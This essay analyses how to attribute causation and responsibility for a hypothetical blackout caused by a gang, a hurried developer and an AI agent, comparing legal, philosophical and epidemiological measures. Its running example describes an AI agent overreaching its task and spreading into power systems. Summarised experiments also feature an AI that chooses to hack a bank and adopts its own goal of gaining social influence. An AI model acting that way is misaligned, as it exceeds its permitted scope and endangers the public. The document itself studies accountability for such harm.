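Nobody has shown that any one definition of "cause" is correct. In *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, Beckers (2021) argues that testing definitions on examples cannot produce a consensus, and derives twelve more definitions by combining six meanings of "sufficient" with two of "necessary".

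### When the blackout needed all three factors

Let M be 1 if the gang gives its order, P be 1 if the developer is under competitive pressure, A be 1 if its agent goes beyond its task when it runs, and B be 1 if there is a blackout. On the original facts, the fault reached the market only because of the pressure, and the blackout needed both the order and the fault:

A = P, and B = min(M, A).

The second equation makes B equal to 1 only if M and A are both 1. Setting any of the three factors to 0 prevents the blackout, so all three are but-for causes.

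If a factor passes the but-for test, no further test is necessary. Wright shows that every but-for cause passes the NESS test, and Halpern proves that a single but-for cause passes every version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. Wright advises courts to try the but-for test first and use the others only if a factor fails it.

### When either of two factors was enough

Suppose instead that the agent would have overreached however carefully the developer had tested it, so A no longer depends on P. Suppose also that the rush led the developer to ship the agent's program for disabling computers without a limit on where it could run. This program would have copied itself into the supply systems even if the agent had stayed where it belonged. On the night, both reached the supply systems at the same moment:

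B = min(M, max(A, P)).

Only the gang's misuse (M) passes the but-for test. Relying on that test would mean blaming the gang alone and clearing both the agent's conduct (A) and the developer's rush (P), which is absurd. All three count as causes under the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test, because M and A together were enough to produce the disaster, and so were M and P.

The two Halpern-Pearl versions disagree about whether A and P are each a cause. Under the 2005 version, the analyst can test A in a situation where P is 0. The blackout then depends on A, so A is a cause, and P is a cause for the same reason. Under the 2015 version, P has to stay at 1 unless it is part of X, the candidate cause. Removing A alone leaves the blackout in place, but removing A and P together prevents it. The pair is therefore the cause, and each factor is only "part of a cause".

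The 2015 version is more useful for prevention because it distinguishes a disaster that needed both factors from one in which either was enough. Under the 2005 version, each factor counts as a separate cause in both situations. If A and P are a cause only as a pair under the 2015 version, an engineer can tell that fixing one would not have prevented the disaster.

But the answer depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern illustrates this with a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could have started. If the model records whether the fire came from lightning alone, the match alone or both, the lightning and the match are each causes under the 2015 version too. If the analyst adds only a variable for "match but no lightning", the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one. In the same way, an analyst could keep the developer's rush from counting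 as a cause by adding only a variable for "the program spread but the agent did not". Halpern regards this dependence on variables as a virtue, since they show what the analyst cares about. It is also a good reason for a regulator to publish its equations and treat rival explanations alike.

Structural factors often have many small sources, which the but-for test is especially likely to miss. Wright discusses a 1904 New York judgment, *Warren v. Parkhurst*, in which 26 mills polluted a creek. No mill's discharge was enough to cause the stench, and probably none was necessary, but the court held that they had all caused it. Competitive pressure can work the same way. Suppose five rivals were about to launch, and any three launches would have been enough to hurry the developer. No single launch was necessary or sufficient, but each was a necessary part of a sufficient set with two others, so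 all five are causes under the NESS test.

### When a rival's agent was waiting

Another version of the case keeps the original facts but adds that a rival's agent with the same fault was already on sale. The gang would have used that agent if this developer had withheld its own, and the same region would have lost power an hour later than it did.

Under the but-for test, the developer can avoid a finding of causation by truthfully saying that its release made no difference. The rival could have used the same defence if the gang had chosen its agent instead. Whenever two companies sell equally faulty products, each could escape a finding by pointing to the other's product.

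The defence fails under the NESS test. The gang's order, the developer's release, the fault and the link between the company's networks were together enough for the blackout. The other three would not have been enough without the release, so the release contributed. The rival's release did not contribute, because the rival's agent never entered the company's network and the conditions for a blackout by that route were incomplete.

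The Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same result if the model has a separate variable for whether each agent ran. If we hold fixed the fact that the rival's agent did not run, removing the developer's release prevents the blackout, so the release was a cause. No similar argument works for the rival, because the developer's agent ran anyway. Halpern notes that in cases of preemption, a model can identify the real cause only if it includes something that would differ depending on which candidate caused the harm. In a shooting, this might be the side where the bullet entered. Here it would be logs that identify the agent.

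| Version of the case | But-for | NESS | Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Halpern-Pearl, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The blackout needed M, A and P | M, A, P | M, A, P | M, A, P | M, A, P |
| It needed M and either A or P | M only | M, A, P | M, A, P | M, and the pair A and P |
| A rival's agent was waiting | The order, not the release | The order and the release | The order and the release | The order and the release |

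Some people try to save the but-for test by describing the outcome in more detail. The rival's agent would have caused a blackout an hour later, so without the release there would have been no blackout *at that time*. Wright objects that enough detail can turn anything into a cause. If the outcome is described as a death in pink braces, the braces count as a cause because that outcome could not have happened without them. Adding the time also fails if the rival's agent would have caused the blackout at the same moment.

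A better argument for the developer is that its release determined only which agent the gang used, like the switch in a railway example that Halpern discusses. An engineer flips the switch, sending a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin and the train arrives as it would have anyway, so it seems wrong to say that the flip caused its arrival. If the causal model has one variable for "which agent ran", the developer's release is likewise not a cause under the 2015 definition.

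But the comparison is weak. A train must take one track or the other, but the gang could have run both agents or neither, so separate variables describe the situation better. The engineer also did nothing to move the train, whereas the developer supplied the agent that did the damage. "Someone else would have released it" therefore fails as an answer to what caused this blackout.

Replaceability may still be relevant to other questions. Wright (2022), in *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, treats it as a possible limit on damages that applies only if the loss would have occurred without anyone's wrongful conduct. The gang's crime alone would rule out that limit. Replaceability is also a serious policy argument, and Anthropic used a version of it when it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. If the rival's agent was ready for use, this developer's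 restraint would have achieved little, but a rule that kept both agents off the market would have prevented the blackout. A regulator should therefore apply the but-for test to both releases together as well as to each one.

### Where a chain of causes breaks

The equation A = P combines several steps. The rival's launch led the developer to skip the test, and skipping the test let the fault through. But if the test would have missed the fault anyway, running it would not have prevented the blackout. In that case, the pressure still caused the developer to skip the test, but by the but-for test neither the pressure nor the skipping caused the blackout. The developer can check whether the cancelled test would have caught the fault by running it on the preserved agent.

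Wright's account of unused safeguards complicates this conclusion. In a 1928 Alabama case, a company rented out a car with bad brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. Neither failure passes the but-for test, because the other alone would have led to the same accident. Wright agrees with the court that the bad brakes were not a cause. Brakes can matter only once someone tries to use them, so the driver's failure was the cause. By the same reasoning, if a developer never ran a defective test, the developer contributed to the blackout and the test's designer did not.

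This reasoning is disputed. Wright admits that his first explanation of such cases could seemingly be used to support the opposite result, and another legal scholar, David Fischer, concluded that no causal test resolves them. If the equations include both failures, the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition counts each as a cause, while the 2015 version counts only the two together as a cause.

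An investigator can ask why the skipped test would have missed the fault. If no test available at the time could have found it, the developer had no working safeguard to neglect, and the pressure led the developer to skip the test but did not cause the disaster. If a better test existed and someone had supplied a poor one, the investigator should report both the poor test and the decision to skip it, and say that either was enough to let the fault through.

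Even if each event in a chain caused the next, the first may not have caused the last. Halpern retells a story by the philosopher Ned Hall about a boy with a disease that isn't fatal. One dose of medicine cures him, but two would kill him. A doctor treats him on Monday, so Tuesday's doctor does not. The Monday treatment caused the lack of treatment on Tuesday, which caused the boy to stay alive. But the Monday treatment did not cause him to stay alive, because without it he would have been ill for another day and then had his single dose on Tuesday. Readers follow an AcciMap's arrows from top to bottom, but an investigator should also test directly whether the factors at the top caused the disaster.

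Even if the chain holds, uncertainty about each link compounds. The developer's records made it about 86% likely that the rival's launch was a reason for skipping the test. Suppose it is also 86% likely that the developer would have run the test without the launch. Suppose an investigator then gives an 80% chance that the test would have revealed the fault, a 90% chance that the developer would have acted on it, and a 70% chance that the gang would have found no substitute, with each figure assuming that the earlier steps hold. Multiplying all four figures gives a 43% chance that the pressure was a but-for cause. The NESS test doesn't require the lack of a substitute, so the chance under that test is 62%. On the same evidence, the pressure was more likely than not a cause under the NESS test, but not under the but-for test.

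### Absences and norms

The skipped test can be a cause of the blackout even though it is an omission. The equations represent it with a variable, like any other event. The variable for the test is 0, and if setting it to 1 prevents the blackout, the omission is a cause. In Wright's explanation, an omission usually contributes to a harm through the failure of a process that would have prevented it. Here the process was a test, a warning and a repair, and it failed at the first step.

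Far too many absences pass the test. The rival, a university laboratory or a curious customer could also have tested the agent. Halpern gives the example of a hospital with 100 doctors, where a patient stays ill because his assigned doctor forgets to give him his medicine. Any of the other 99 could have given it to him, but nobody would list them all as causes.

Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, deal with this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. AC2 may then rely on an imagined situation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. It is more normal for the assigned doctor to treat the patient than to forget, so that doctor's omission still counts as a cause. It isn't normal for an unassigned doctor to step in, so the other 99 doctors' omissions no longer count. The developer had usually run the overreach test before earlier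 releases, so its omission still counts too. Companies don't normally test their competitors' products, so the rival's omission doesn't count.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens, what is morally right, or what a convention or law requires, and these can conflict. Halpern notes that a seat belt below the legal standard could count as a cause of a death, but if a belt that met the standard broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances. No law required the overreach test, so if the law is the only norm, the agent resembles the belt that met the standard, and the skipped test would not be listed as a cause. The skipped test would still be listed if the norm were the developer's own practice.

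This conflict supports the main objection to the method, that using norms brings blame into a factual question. Whether a fault got through because a test wasn't run shouldn't depend on whether the law required the test. Wright insists on keeping blame separate from causation, and removed restrictions that earlier scholars had put on the NESS test to make it fit everyday judgements. Halpern concedes that an analyst could defeat any causal claim by choosing a suitable ranking. He also shows that a ranking can reproduce the legal rule that someone who carelessly spills petrol isn't a cause of the fire if another person maliciously lights it. Under a similar ranking, the developer wouldn't count as a cause of the blackout, because the gang acted maliciously.

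He replies that rankings need not be arbitrary, because psychologists have studied what people treat as normal and the law supplies standards. This makes a ranking easier to defend, but the ranking still depends partly on blame, because those psychologists found that moral judgement affects what people treat as normal. A more convincing reply is that nobody avoids norms altogether. An analyst who leaves the 99 doctors out of the equations makes the same choice without saying so. Wright also uses norms, since he identifies wrongful conduct before asking whether it contributed.

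The safest method is to test each proposed omission without ranking them, then use a published norm to decide which of those that pass belong in the report. The rule of power and duty, which investigators use to decide where to stop tracing causes, would also work here. If a legislature later makes the overreach test compulsory, the list of omissions worth reporting may change, but the finding about what let the fault through will not.

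### Incidents with several AI agents

All these tests assume that the investigator knows who did what, which is harder to establish when AI agents delegate work to each other. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that gives a task to a second agent, which uses an outside company's add-on to fetch sensitive data. The log records the second agent's request but not who started the task. The paper proposes measuring the share of actions for which investigators can recover the whole chain. It concludes that tracing who caused an outcome across such chains remains a largely unsolved problem.

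When the records are complete, *AUDITA* applies the 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition by replaying the incident with one agent's message changed and certain others kept as they were, then checking whether the harm still occurs. It also grades each contribution, but the grades need not add up to one, so they are not shares. The replays are exact only with open-weight models, fixed random seeds, fixed versions of every tool and one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. If a model runs on its developer's servers, an outside investigator will usually learn only how often a result occurs, such as in 45 of 50 replays.

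*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) develops a method for such uncertain cases that accounts for what each agent could do. It also studies agents that weigh their expected reward against the responsibility they might incur. If developers built such agents, the choice of test would affect the agents' behavior. An agent that avoided only but-for responsibility could escape it by making sure another agent was ready to do the same harm.

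Computation is another limit. With 30 yes-or-no events, an analyst could hold fixed more than a billion different sets of facts. Halpern proves that checking even a single cause is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *AUDITA* therefore searches exhaustively only within small slices of an incident, and the result depends partly on where the investigator sets their boundaries.

Some harms have no single faulty agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a group of agents can behave in ways that none of them does alone. The 2015 definition can still be useful here, because it allows a group to be the cause when no member is one individually. Suppose any two of three agents could have overloaded a power company's control system, and all three did so together. Removing one agent would not have prevented the overload, but removing any two would have,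 so each pair counts as a cause. Given that finding, a regulator could limit how many agents may send commands at once, even if each agent had passed its own safety tests.

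## Measuring how much each factor contributed

Once an investigator has established several causes, officials and journalists will want to know how much each one contributed. That question has more than one meaning, and the answers can differ widely. From the same figures for the power-company blackout, an analyst could correctly calculate that competitive pressure contributed 0%, 26%, 67% or 97%.

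The table below gives invented probabilities of a regional blackout, depending on which of three factors are present: the gang's order (M), the agent's overreach (A) and competitive pressure on the developer (P). It includes these factors because all three passed a test of causation.

| Factors present | Probability of a blackout |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| M | 0.02 |
| A | 0.01 |
| P | 0 |
| M and A | 0.20 |
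| M and P | 0.10 |
| A and P | 0.05 |
| M, A and P | 0.60 |

Pressure alone adds no risk, because a hurried release harms nobody until somebody misuses the agent or the agent overreaches. But when M and A are both present, adding P triples the risk. For example, a hurried developer might have left out an alarm that would have warned it about the spread. The first calculations assume that an analyst can remove any one factor and leave the others in place.

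### Attributable fractions

The *attributable fraction* is the share of a risk that would disappear without one factor. If p₁ is the risk with the factor and p₀ the risk without it, the fraction is (p₁ − p₀) ÷ p₁, or 1 − p₀/p₁. Here p₁ is always 0.60.

| Factor removed | Remaining risk (p₀) | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0.05 | 92% |
| A | 0.10 | 83% |
| P | 0.20 | 67% |

The fractions correctly add up to 242%. A model that the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced in 1976 explains why. In it, a *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a case of disease, and each condition in the set is a *component cause*. Removing any component stops that set from producing the case, so the same case can be attributable to every component.

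Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer. People who neither smoke nor drink have 1 case per 100,000 person-years, drinkers have 3, smokers have 4, and people who do both have 12. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so 75% of their cases are attributable to smoking. If they had never drunk alcohol, it would have been 4, so 67% are attributable to alcohol. The two figures add up to 142% because some of the cancers needed both smoking and alcohol, and these are counted in both figures.

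The same reasoning works for 100 situations like the power-company case, in which all three factors are present and 60 blackouts occur. M alone would produce 2 blackouts, and A alone would produce 1. Together they would produce 20, so 17 of those occur only when both are present. Continuing this way accounts for all 60.

| Factors that the blackout needed | Blackouts per 100 situations |
|---|---|
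| M, A and P | 28 |
| M and A | 17 |
| M and P | 8 |
| A and P | 4 |
| M | 2 |
| A | 1 |

Removing M would prevent 55 blackouts, removing A would prevent 50 and removing P would prevent 40. These add up to 145, or 242% of the 60 blackouts, because the sum counts 28 blackouts three times and 29 twice.

Researchers still disagree about whether attributable fractions can acceptably add up to more than 100%, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*. But insisting on a total of 100% can lead to bad arguments. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to workplace exposures. As Rothman and Greenland recount, critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and objected that much less than 40% was left for work. But a cancer that needed both asbestos and smoking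 belongs in both percentages. An official who hears that 92% of the blackout risk is attributable to misuse could make the same mistake and conclude that competition can account for at most 8%.

A regulator who needs figures that add up to 100% can instead report the share of risk that came from each combination of factors. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* proposes this kind of weighting for diseases. For the blackout, 47% of the risk needed all three factors, 28% needed only M and A, 13% only M and P, 7% only A and P, and 5% a single factor. This is probably the best short summary of the table because it shows how much of the risk came from factors acting together.

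However, the combinations are an inference, which assumes that no factor ever prevents a blackout and that no blackout had two complete sufficient causes at once. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example with two people and two exposures. Either exposure alone makes one of the two people ill, and both exposures together make both ill. Each person may react to a different exposure, or one may fall ill from either exposure and the other only from the combination. The rates are the same in both cases, but only in the second case does one of the illnesses require both exposures.

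Like the but-for test, the attributable fraction leaves out a factor's contribution to harm that would have happened anyway. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a distinction between *excess* cases, which would not have occurred without the factor, and *etiologic* cases, which the factor helped to cause. An attributable fraction counts only the excess cases.

### Shapley shares

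The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides the whole 0.60 among the factors. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies it to harm with several wrongdoers. The analyst starts with no factors, adds them one at a time and records how much each one raises the risk. The amounts depend on the order, so the analyst repeats this for every possible order and averages the amounts for each factor.

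| Order in which factors are added | Added by M | Added by A | Added by P |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, A, P | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| M, P, A | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| A, M, P | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| A, P, M | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| P, M, A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| P, A, M | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Average | 0.238 | 0.208 | 0.153 |
| Share of 0.60 | 39.7% | 34.7% | 25.6% |

Dividing each blackout equally among the factors it needed gives the same result. Of the 60 blackouts, M's share is the 2 that needed only M, half of the 17 and half of the 8 that needed M and one other factor, and a third of the 28 that needed all three, which makes 23.8.

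The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that meets four reasonable conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable factors get equal shares, a factor that never changes the risk gets nothing, and the shares for two separate harms add up to the shares for both together. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* argues for the Shapley value over the NESS test partly because it meets such conditions.

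The average combines very different values for competitive pressure (P). If P comes first, it gets 0%, because there is not yet an attack or an overreach for it to make worse. If it comes last, it gets 67%. In the middle, it gets 13% after M or 7% after A. The weight of a background cause therefore depends on where the analyst places it in the order. Many people would put competitive pressure first because it existed before the gang did, and so give it no weight without noticing.

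*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) divides the total in one fixed order based on the sequence of effects. This avoids averaging over orders that could never happen. But the fact that the pressure came first can justify two very different shares for it. The pressure gets 0% if the analyst starts with no factors present and adds it first, but 67% if the analyst starts with all the factors present and removes it first.

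Rothman and Greenland give a reason to doubt any division of an outcome among its causes. Some fowl develop yellow shanks, but only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one of them and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who owns only that strain and feeds some birds white corn, calls it environmental. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to allocate a portion to each. The same problem arises if blackouts happen only when a developer rushes a release and a gang attacks. A regulator in a country where every developer is rushed would see blackouts only where gangs attack, and would blame misuse. A regulator in a country where gangs attack constantly would see blackouts only after rushed releases, and would blame competition.

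Because of this objection, a Shapley share cannot be read as a measurement of what happened on the night. The shares can still help people divide something, such as a bill, if they have agreed on the rule beforehand. Even then, treating the factors equally is a choice. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez use a weighted version in which responsibility also affects the division. If M had twice the weight of each of the other factors, its share would rise from 39.7% to 54.4%.

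### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern measure how close a factor came to being decisive. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the factor. The factor's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(k + 1), or 0 if it was not a cause. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each winning vote was decisive and has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote became decisive, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

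This measure uses equations instead of probabilities. When the blackout needed all three factors, each has a degree of 1. When either A or P was enough alongside M, M still has a degree of 1, but A and P each have a degree of 1/2, because each becomes decisive only after the analyst makes one change, setting the other to 0. If five rivals were about to launch and any three launches would have hurried the developer, each launch has a degree of 1/3, because it becomes decisive only if two others drop out.

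The equations also give attributable fractions and Shapley shares, if the analyst treats a blackout as certain once the necessary factors are present.

| Measure | Blackout needed M, A and P | Blackout needed M and either A or P |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable fraction | 100% each | M 100%, A 0%, P 0% |
| Shapley share | 33% each | M 67%, A 17%, P 17% |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | M 1, A 1/2, P 1/2 |

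For an overdetermined disaster, the attributable fraction is the worst of the three measures to publish alone, because readers would take it to mean that A and P did not contribute.

The degree of responsibility is harder to settle when one cause takes effect before another that would have had the same result. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first. Her throw has a degree of 1 if an analyst may hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. But an analyst could reject that assumption as unreasonable, because his rock would have hit the bottle if she hadn't thrown, and her degree would then be 1/2. A developer would argue for 1/2 on the same grounds if a rival's faulty agent was on the market and would have caused the same disaster, but its release could also be given a degree of 1.

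The degree of responsibility doesn't depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should expect their action to have, given what they believed beforehand. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

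An investigator can calculate the degree of blame from the beliefs people actually had or the ones they should have had. Suppose the developer's managers thought there was a 1% chance that skipping the test would be decisive for a blackout, but warnings from their engineers justified an estimate of 20%. Their degree of blame is 0.01 by the first standard and 0.20 by the second. Neither figure accounts for intentions, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out, so the gang's malice doesn't raise its degree of blame.

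### The probability of necessity

An attributable fraction describes risk across many similar situations, but a family that lost someone in the blackout wants to know about that particular blackout. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that the blackout would not have happened without a factor, given that the factor was present and the blackout did happen.

Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that this equals 1 − p₀/p₁ under two assumptions. The first, *no confounding*, is that situations with and without the factor don't differ in other ways that affect the risk. The second, *no prevention*, is that the factor never stops a blackout that would otherwise have happened.

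Of 100 situations with all three factors, 60 lead to blackouts, and without the pressure 20 would. If pressure never prevents a blackout, those 20 are all among the 60. The other 40 would not have happened without the pressure, so the probability of necessity is 40/60, or 67%. But pressure might sometimes prevent a blackout, for example because a hurried developer ships an agent too clumsy to get into some networks. If it prevents 10 of the 20, only 10 of the 60 blackouts would have happened anyway, and the probability rises to 83%. Without the assumption that pressure never prevents a blackout, 67% is therefore a minimum.

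If a factor exactly doubles a risk, p₀/p₁ is 1/2 and the fraction is 50%. If it more than doubles the risk, the factor was more likely than not necessary. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a more than doubled risk for this reason, and call the practice conservative because the true probability can be higher than the fraction. A smaller increase therefore does not prove that the factor was probably unnecessary. If pressure had raised the risk from 0.35 to 0.60, the fraction would be 42%, but the true probability could still be above 50%.

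Confounding can cause much larger errors, as a hypothetical lawsuit in the same paper shows. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients given a drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not get it. The fraction is 12.5%, which favors the manufacturer. But outside the experiment, where patients chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 non-users.

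The experiment implies that if none of these 2,000 people had taken the drug, 28 would have died. The non-users who died account for all 28, so both users who died would have survived without the drug. The probability of necessity is 100%, not 12.5%, because the patients who would have died anyway had avoided the drug.

Developers under pressure probably also differ from the rest in other ways, perhaps in the experience of their staff or the kind of customers they attract. An analyst who simply compares the two groups could therefore overestimate or underestimate the effect of pressure. The lawsuit also suggests addressing this problem by combining experiments, such as replays of the agent, with records of ordinary use.

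Tian and Pearl also define a *probability of sufficiency*, which is the chance that adding a factor would cause the harm in a case where neither was present. Under the same two assumptions, it equals (p₁ − p₀) ÷ (1 − p₀). For pressure, with M and A present, that is 0.40 ÷ 0.80, or 50%. This figure is more useful than the 67% to a regulator worried about a market that is still calm.

### Attributing extreme weather

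Competitive pressure can make a disaster more likely without appearing as an event in any log an investigator could check. Climate scientists have the same problem with greenhouse gases, because a heatwave has no feature that identifies its cause.

Climate scientists compare the probability of an extreme event in the actual world (p₁) with its probability in a world without human emissions (p₀), and calculate 1 − p₀/p₁, which they call the *fraction of attributable risk*. The world without emissions keeps natural influences such as volcanic eruptions, according to *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* (2017). For a regulator, the equivalent of that world would be a market with the same gangs and agents but without the race.

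*Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) applies the method to the record global temperature of 2015, which was 0.9°C above the 1950–1980 average. The probability of a year at least that warm was below 0.001 with human influences at their 1901 level and 0.46 with present-day influences. The attributable fraction is therefore above 99.7%, so human influence was almost certainly necessary for the record. It was not sufficient, because such a year is still slightly less likely than not with present-day influences.

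In the same calculation, "human influence" is the net result of opposing effects. Human activity causes warm years, but it also produces aerosols, fine particles that cool the planet, and without them the probability would have been 0.59. "Competition" may also combine opposing effects, because a developer with rivals could skip tests but also fix known faults faster to keep its customers. An analyst should therefore name the particular pressure, such as the rival's launch date, rather than a broad factor.

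The result also depends on how the event is defined, as *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (2019) emphasises. The analyst should therefore define the event before calculating the fraction. If the analyst counts every power cut, storms and worn-out equipment will raise p₀ and the fraction will fall. If the analyst counts only blackouts that begin with an AI agent in the supply systems, p₀ will be much lower.

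If the event never happens in climate scientists' simulations of the second world, the estimated fraction is 100%, but *Quantifying statistical uncertainty in the attribution of human influence on severe weather* describes intervals that give a minimum instead. Suppose an analyst runs 50 simulations without one factor and the blackout never happens. The true risk could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If p₁ is 0.60, the analyst can claim a fraction of at least 90%.

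Climate scientists can run physical models of the atmosphere and check them against long records, but nobody has an equally good model of the AI industry. Tian and Pearl caution that such probabilities can be used to predict a policy's effect only if conditions are stable, which is less plausible in economic systems because people keep reacting to new circumstances and to each other. A regulator can reasonably borrow the kind of statement climate scientists make, such as "competition made this blackout about three times as likely", but should expect a much wider margin of error.

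### When factors cause one another or split in two

In the original story, the faulty agent reached the market because of the pressure, but the calculation so far removes the pressure and leaves the agent's overreach in place. If removing P always removes A as well, the risk falls from 0.60 to the 0.02 for M alone, and the attributable fraction for pressure is 97% instead of 67%. If a calmer developer would have had a 62% chance of finding and fixing the fault, as the earlier estimates implied, the remaining risk is 0.62 × 0.02 + 0.38 × 0.20, or about 0.09, and the fraction is 85%.

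The Shapley shares also change if A cannot exist without P. They become 35.8% for pressure, 35.0% for the gang's order and 29.2% for the overreach, so pressure moves from last place to first.

Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) examines ten risk factors for stroke, using data from 32 countries. A better diet prevents some strokes directly, but it also lowers blood pressure, which changes how much a later treatment for blood pressure can achieve. The usual calculations ignore this indirect effect. Ferguson and colleagues instead draw a diagram of which factors affect which, then simulate how removing one changes those that depend on it. They found that when a factor's contribution is averaged over the different orders in which factors could be removed, the error may be smaller than for any particular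 order, because some errors cancel out. Their method requires the diagram to be right. For an AI disaster, an investigator's AcciMap could provide a first draft of the diagram.

Another weakness of Shapley shares is that they depend on how finely the analyst divides the factors. Suppose the analyst splits P into the rival's launch and the lack of a law requiring the test, both of which were needed for the pressure to have its effect. Each gets 18.3%, so the structural share rises from 25.6% to 36.7%, although nothing about the blackout has changed. If the analyst instead splits M into the gang leader who gave the order and the member who obtained the agent, the misuse share rises from 39.7% to 54.4%.

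Anyone who wants to blame a particular category can thus raise its Shapley share by describing it in more detail than the others. Attributable fractions are less vulnerable to this, because each half of P still has a fraction of 67%, though the total for all factors rises to 308%. The best protection for Shapley shares is to fix the list of factors before estimating any probabilities. A regulator could also divide the risk among M, A and P first, then divide each factor's share among its parts.

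### Reporting ranges

In a real case, nobody will know the eight probabilities. Engineers can estimate some of them by replaying the agent, but nobody can replay a market, so the figures for pressure will depend mostly on past releases and expert judgement. An analyst should therefore carry the ranges that the evidence supports through the calculation.

Suppose the risk with all three factors was between 0.45 and 0.75. The table gives ranges for the risk without each factor and keeps the original figures for one factor alone. The attributable fraction for P then ranges from 1 − 0.30/0.45, or about 0.33, to 1 − 0.10/0.75, or about 0.87.

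| Factor | Risk without it | Attributable fraction | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.01–0.10 | 78–99% | 33–52% |
| A | 0.05–0.20 | 56–93% | 23–44% |
| P | 0.10–0.30 | 33–87% | 12–36% |

If there is no confounding, the regulator can say that the gang's order and the agent's overreach were each more likely than not necessary for the blackout, because their attributable fractions both stay above 50%. It cannot say this about the pressure. If a factor might sometimes prevent blackouts, its probability of necessity could be higher than the upper end of its attributable fraction, but the lower end is still a minimum.

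The regulator can also rank M at least as high as P, even though their ranges overlap. Both fractions use the same total risk, whatever its value, and the risk without M is never higher than the risk without P. The regulator cannot rank A against P in this way. A report that attributed exactly 25.6% to the pressure would give a far more precise figure than the evidence justified.

More evidence can narrow the ranges. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives tighter limits from other measured characteristics of the cases, which for AI developers might include their size or the type of agent they sell. The calculation also shows which evidence would help. If investigators showed that the risk without pressure was below 0.225, half the lowest total, the pressure would also be more likely than not a necessary cause.

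## Checking the judgement for bias

The estimates for competitive pressure depend mostly on judgement, and the people making them may favour one kind of cause without noticing. Researchers have found several such biases in experiments on how people explain harm involving AI, and others in studies of professional accident investigators.

### How people assign cause to an AI system

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments with people in Britain and the United States. Fifty people took part in the first and about 160 in each of the others. Everyone read a short story about a man called Henry Brown, an AI system and the hacking of a bank. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how well it could have foreseen the result and how likely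 the losses would have been without it.

| Study | What happened in the story | Cause rating, human | Cause rating, AI | Cause rating, developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack the bank | 42.2 | 80.4 | – |
| 2 | Brown ordered the hack | 82.0 | 62.2 | – |
| 2 | Brown asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 | – |
| 2 | The AI chose both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 | – |
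| 3 | The AI ordered the hack and Brown carried it out | 84.4 | 56.3 | – |
| 3 | The AI asked for money and Brown chose to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 | – |
| 4 | Brown ordered the hack, and the developer had ignored its own test results | 85.7 | 54.3 | 77.9 |
| 4 | Brown asked for money, and the developer had tested too little | 38.1 | 73.3 | 81.8 |
| 5 | Brown ordered the hack from an AI with two parts | 88.7 | Language model 51.8, agent tool 56.7 | – |
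| 5 | Brown asked for money from an AI with two parts | 25.0 | Language model 68.7, agent tool 78.4 | – |

The first two studies suggest that people look for whoever made the harmful decision. When Brown specified the crime, they rated him above the AI, even though the AI did the hacking. When he set a harmless goal, they rated the AI above him. The ratings barely changed if the AI had also developed its own goal of gaining influence over society. An engineer would find that version much more alarming, so public reaction is a poor guide to how serious a case of misalignment is.

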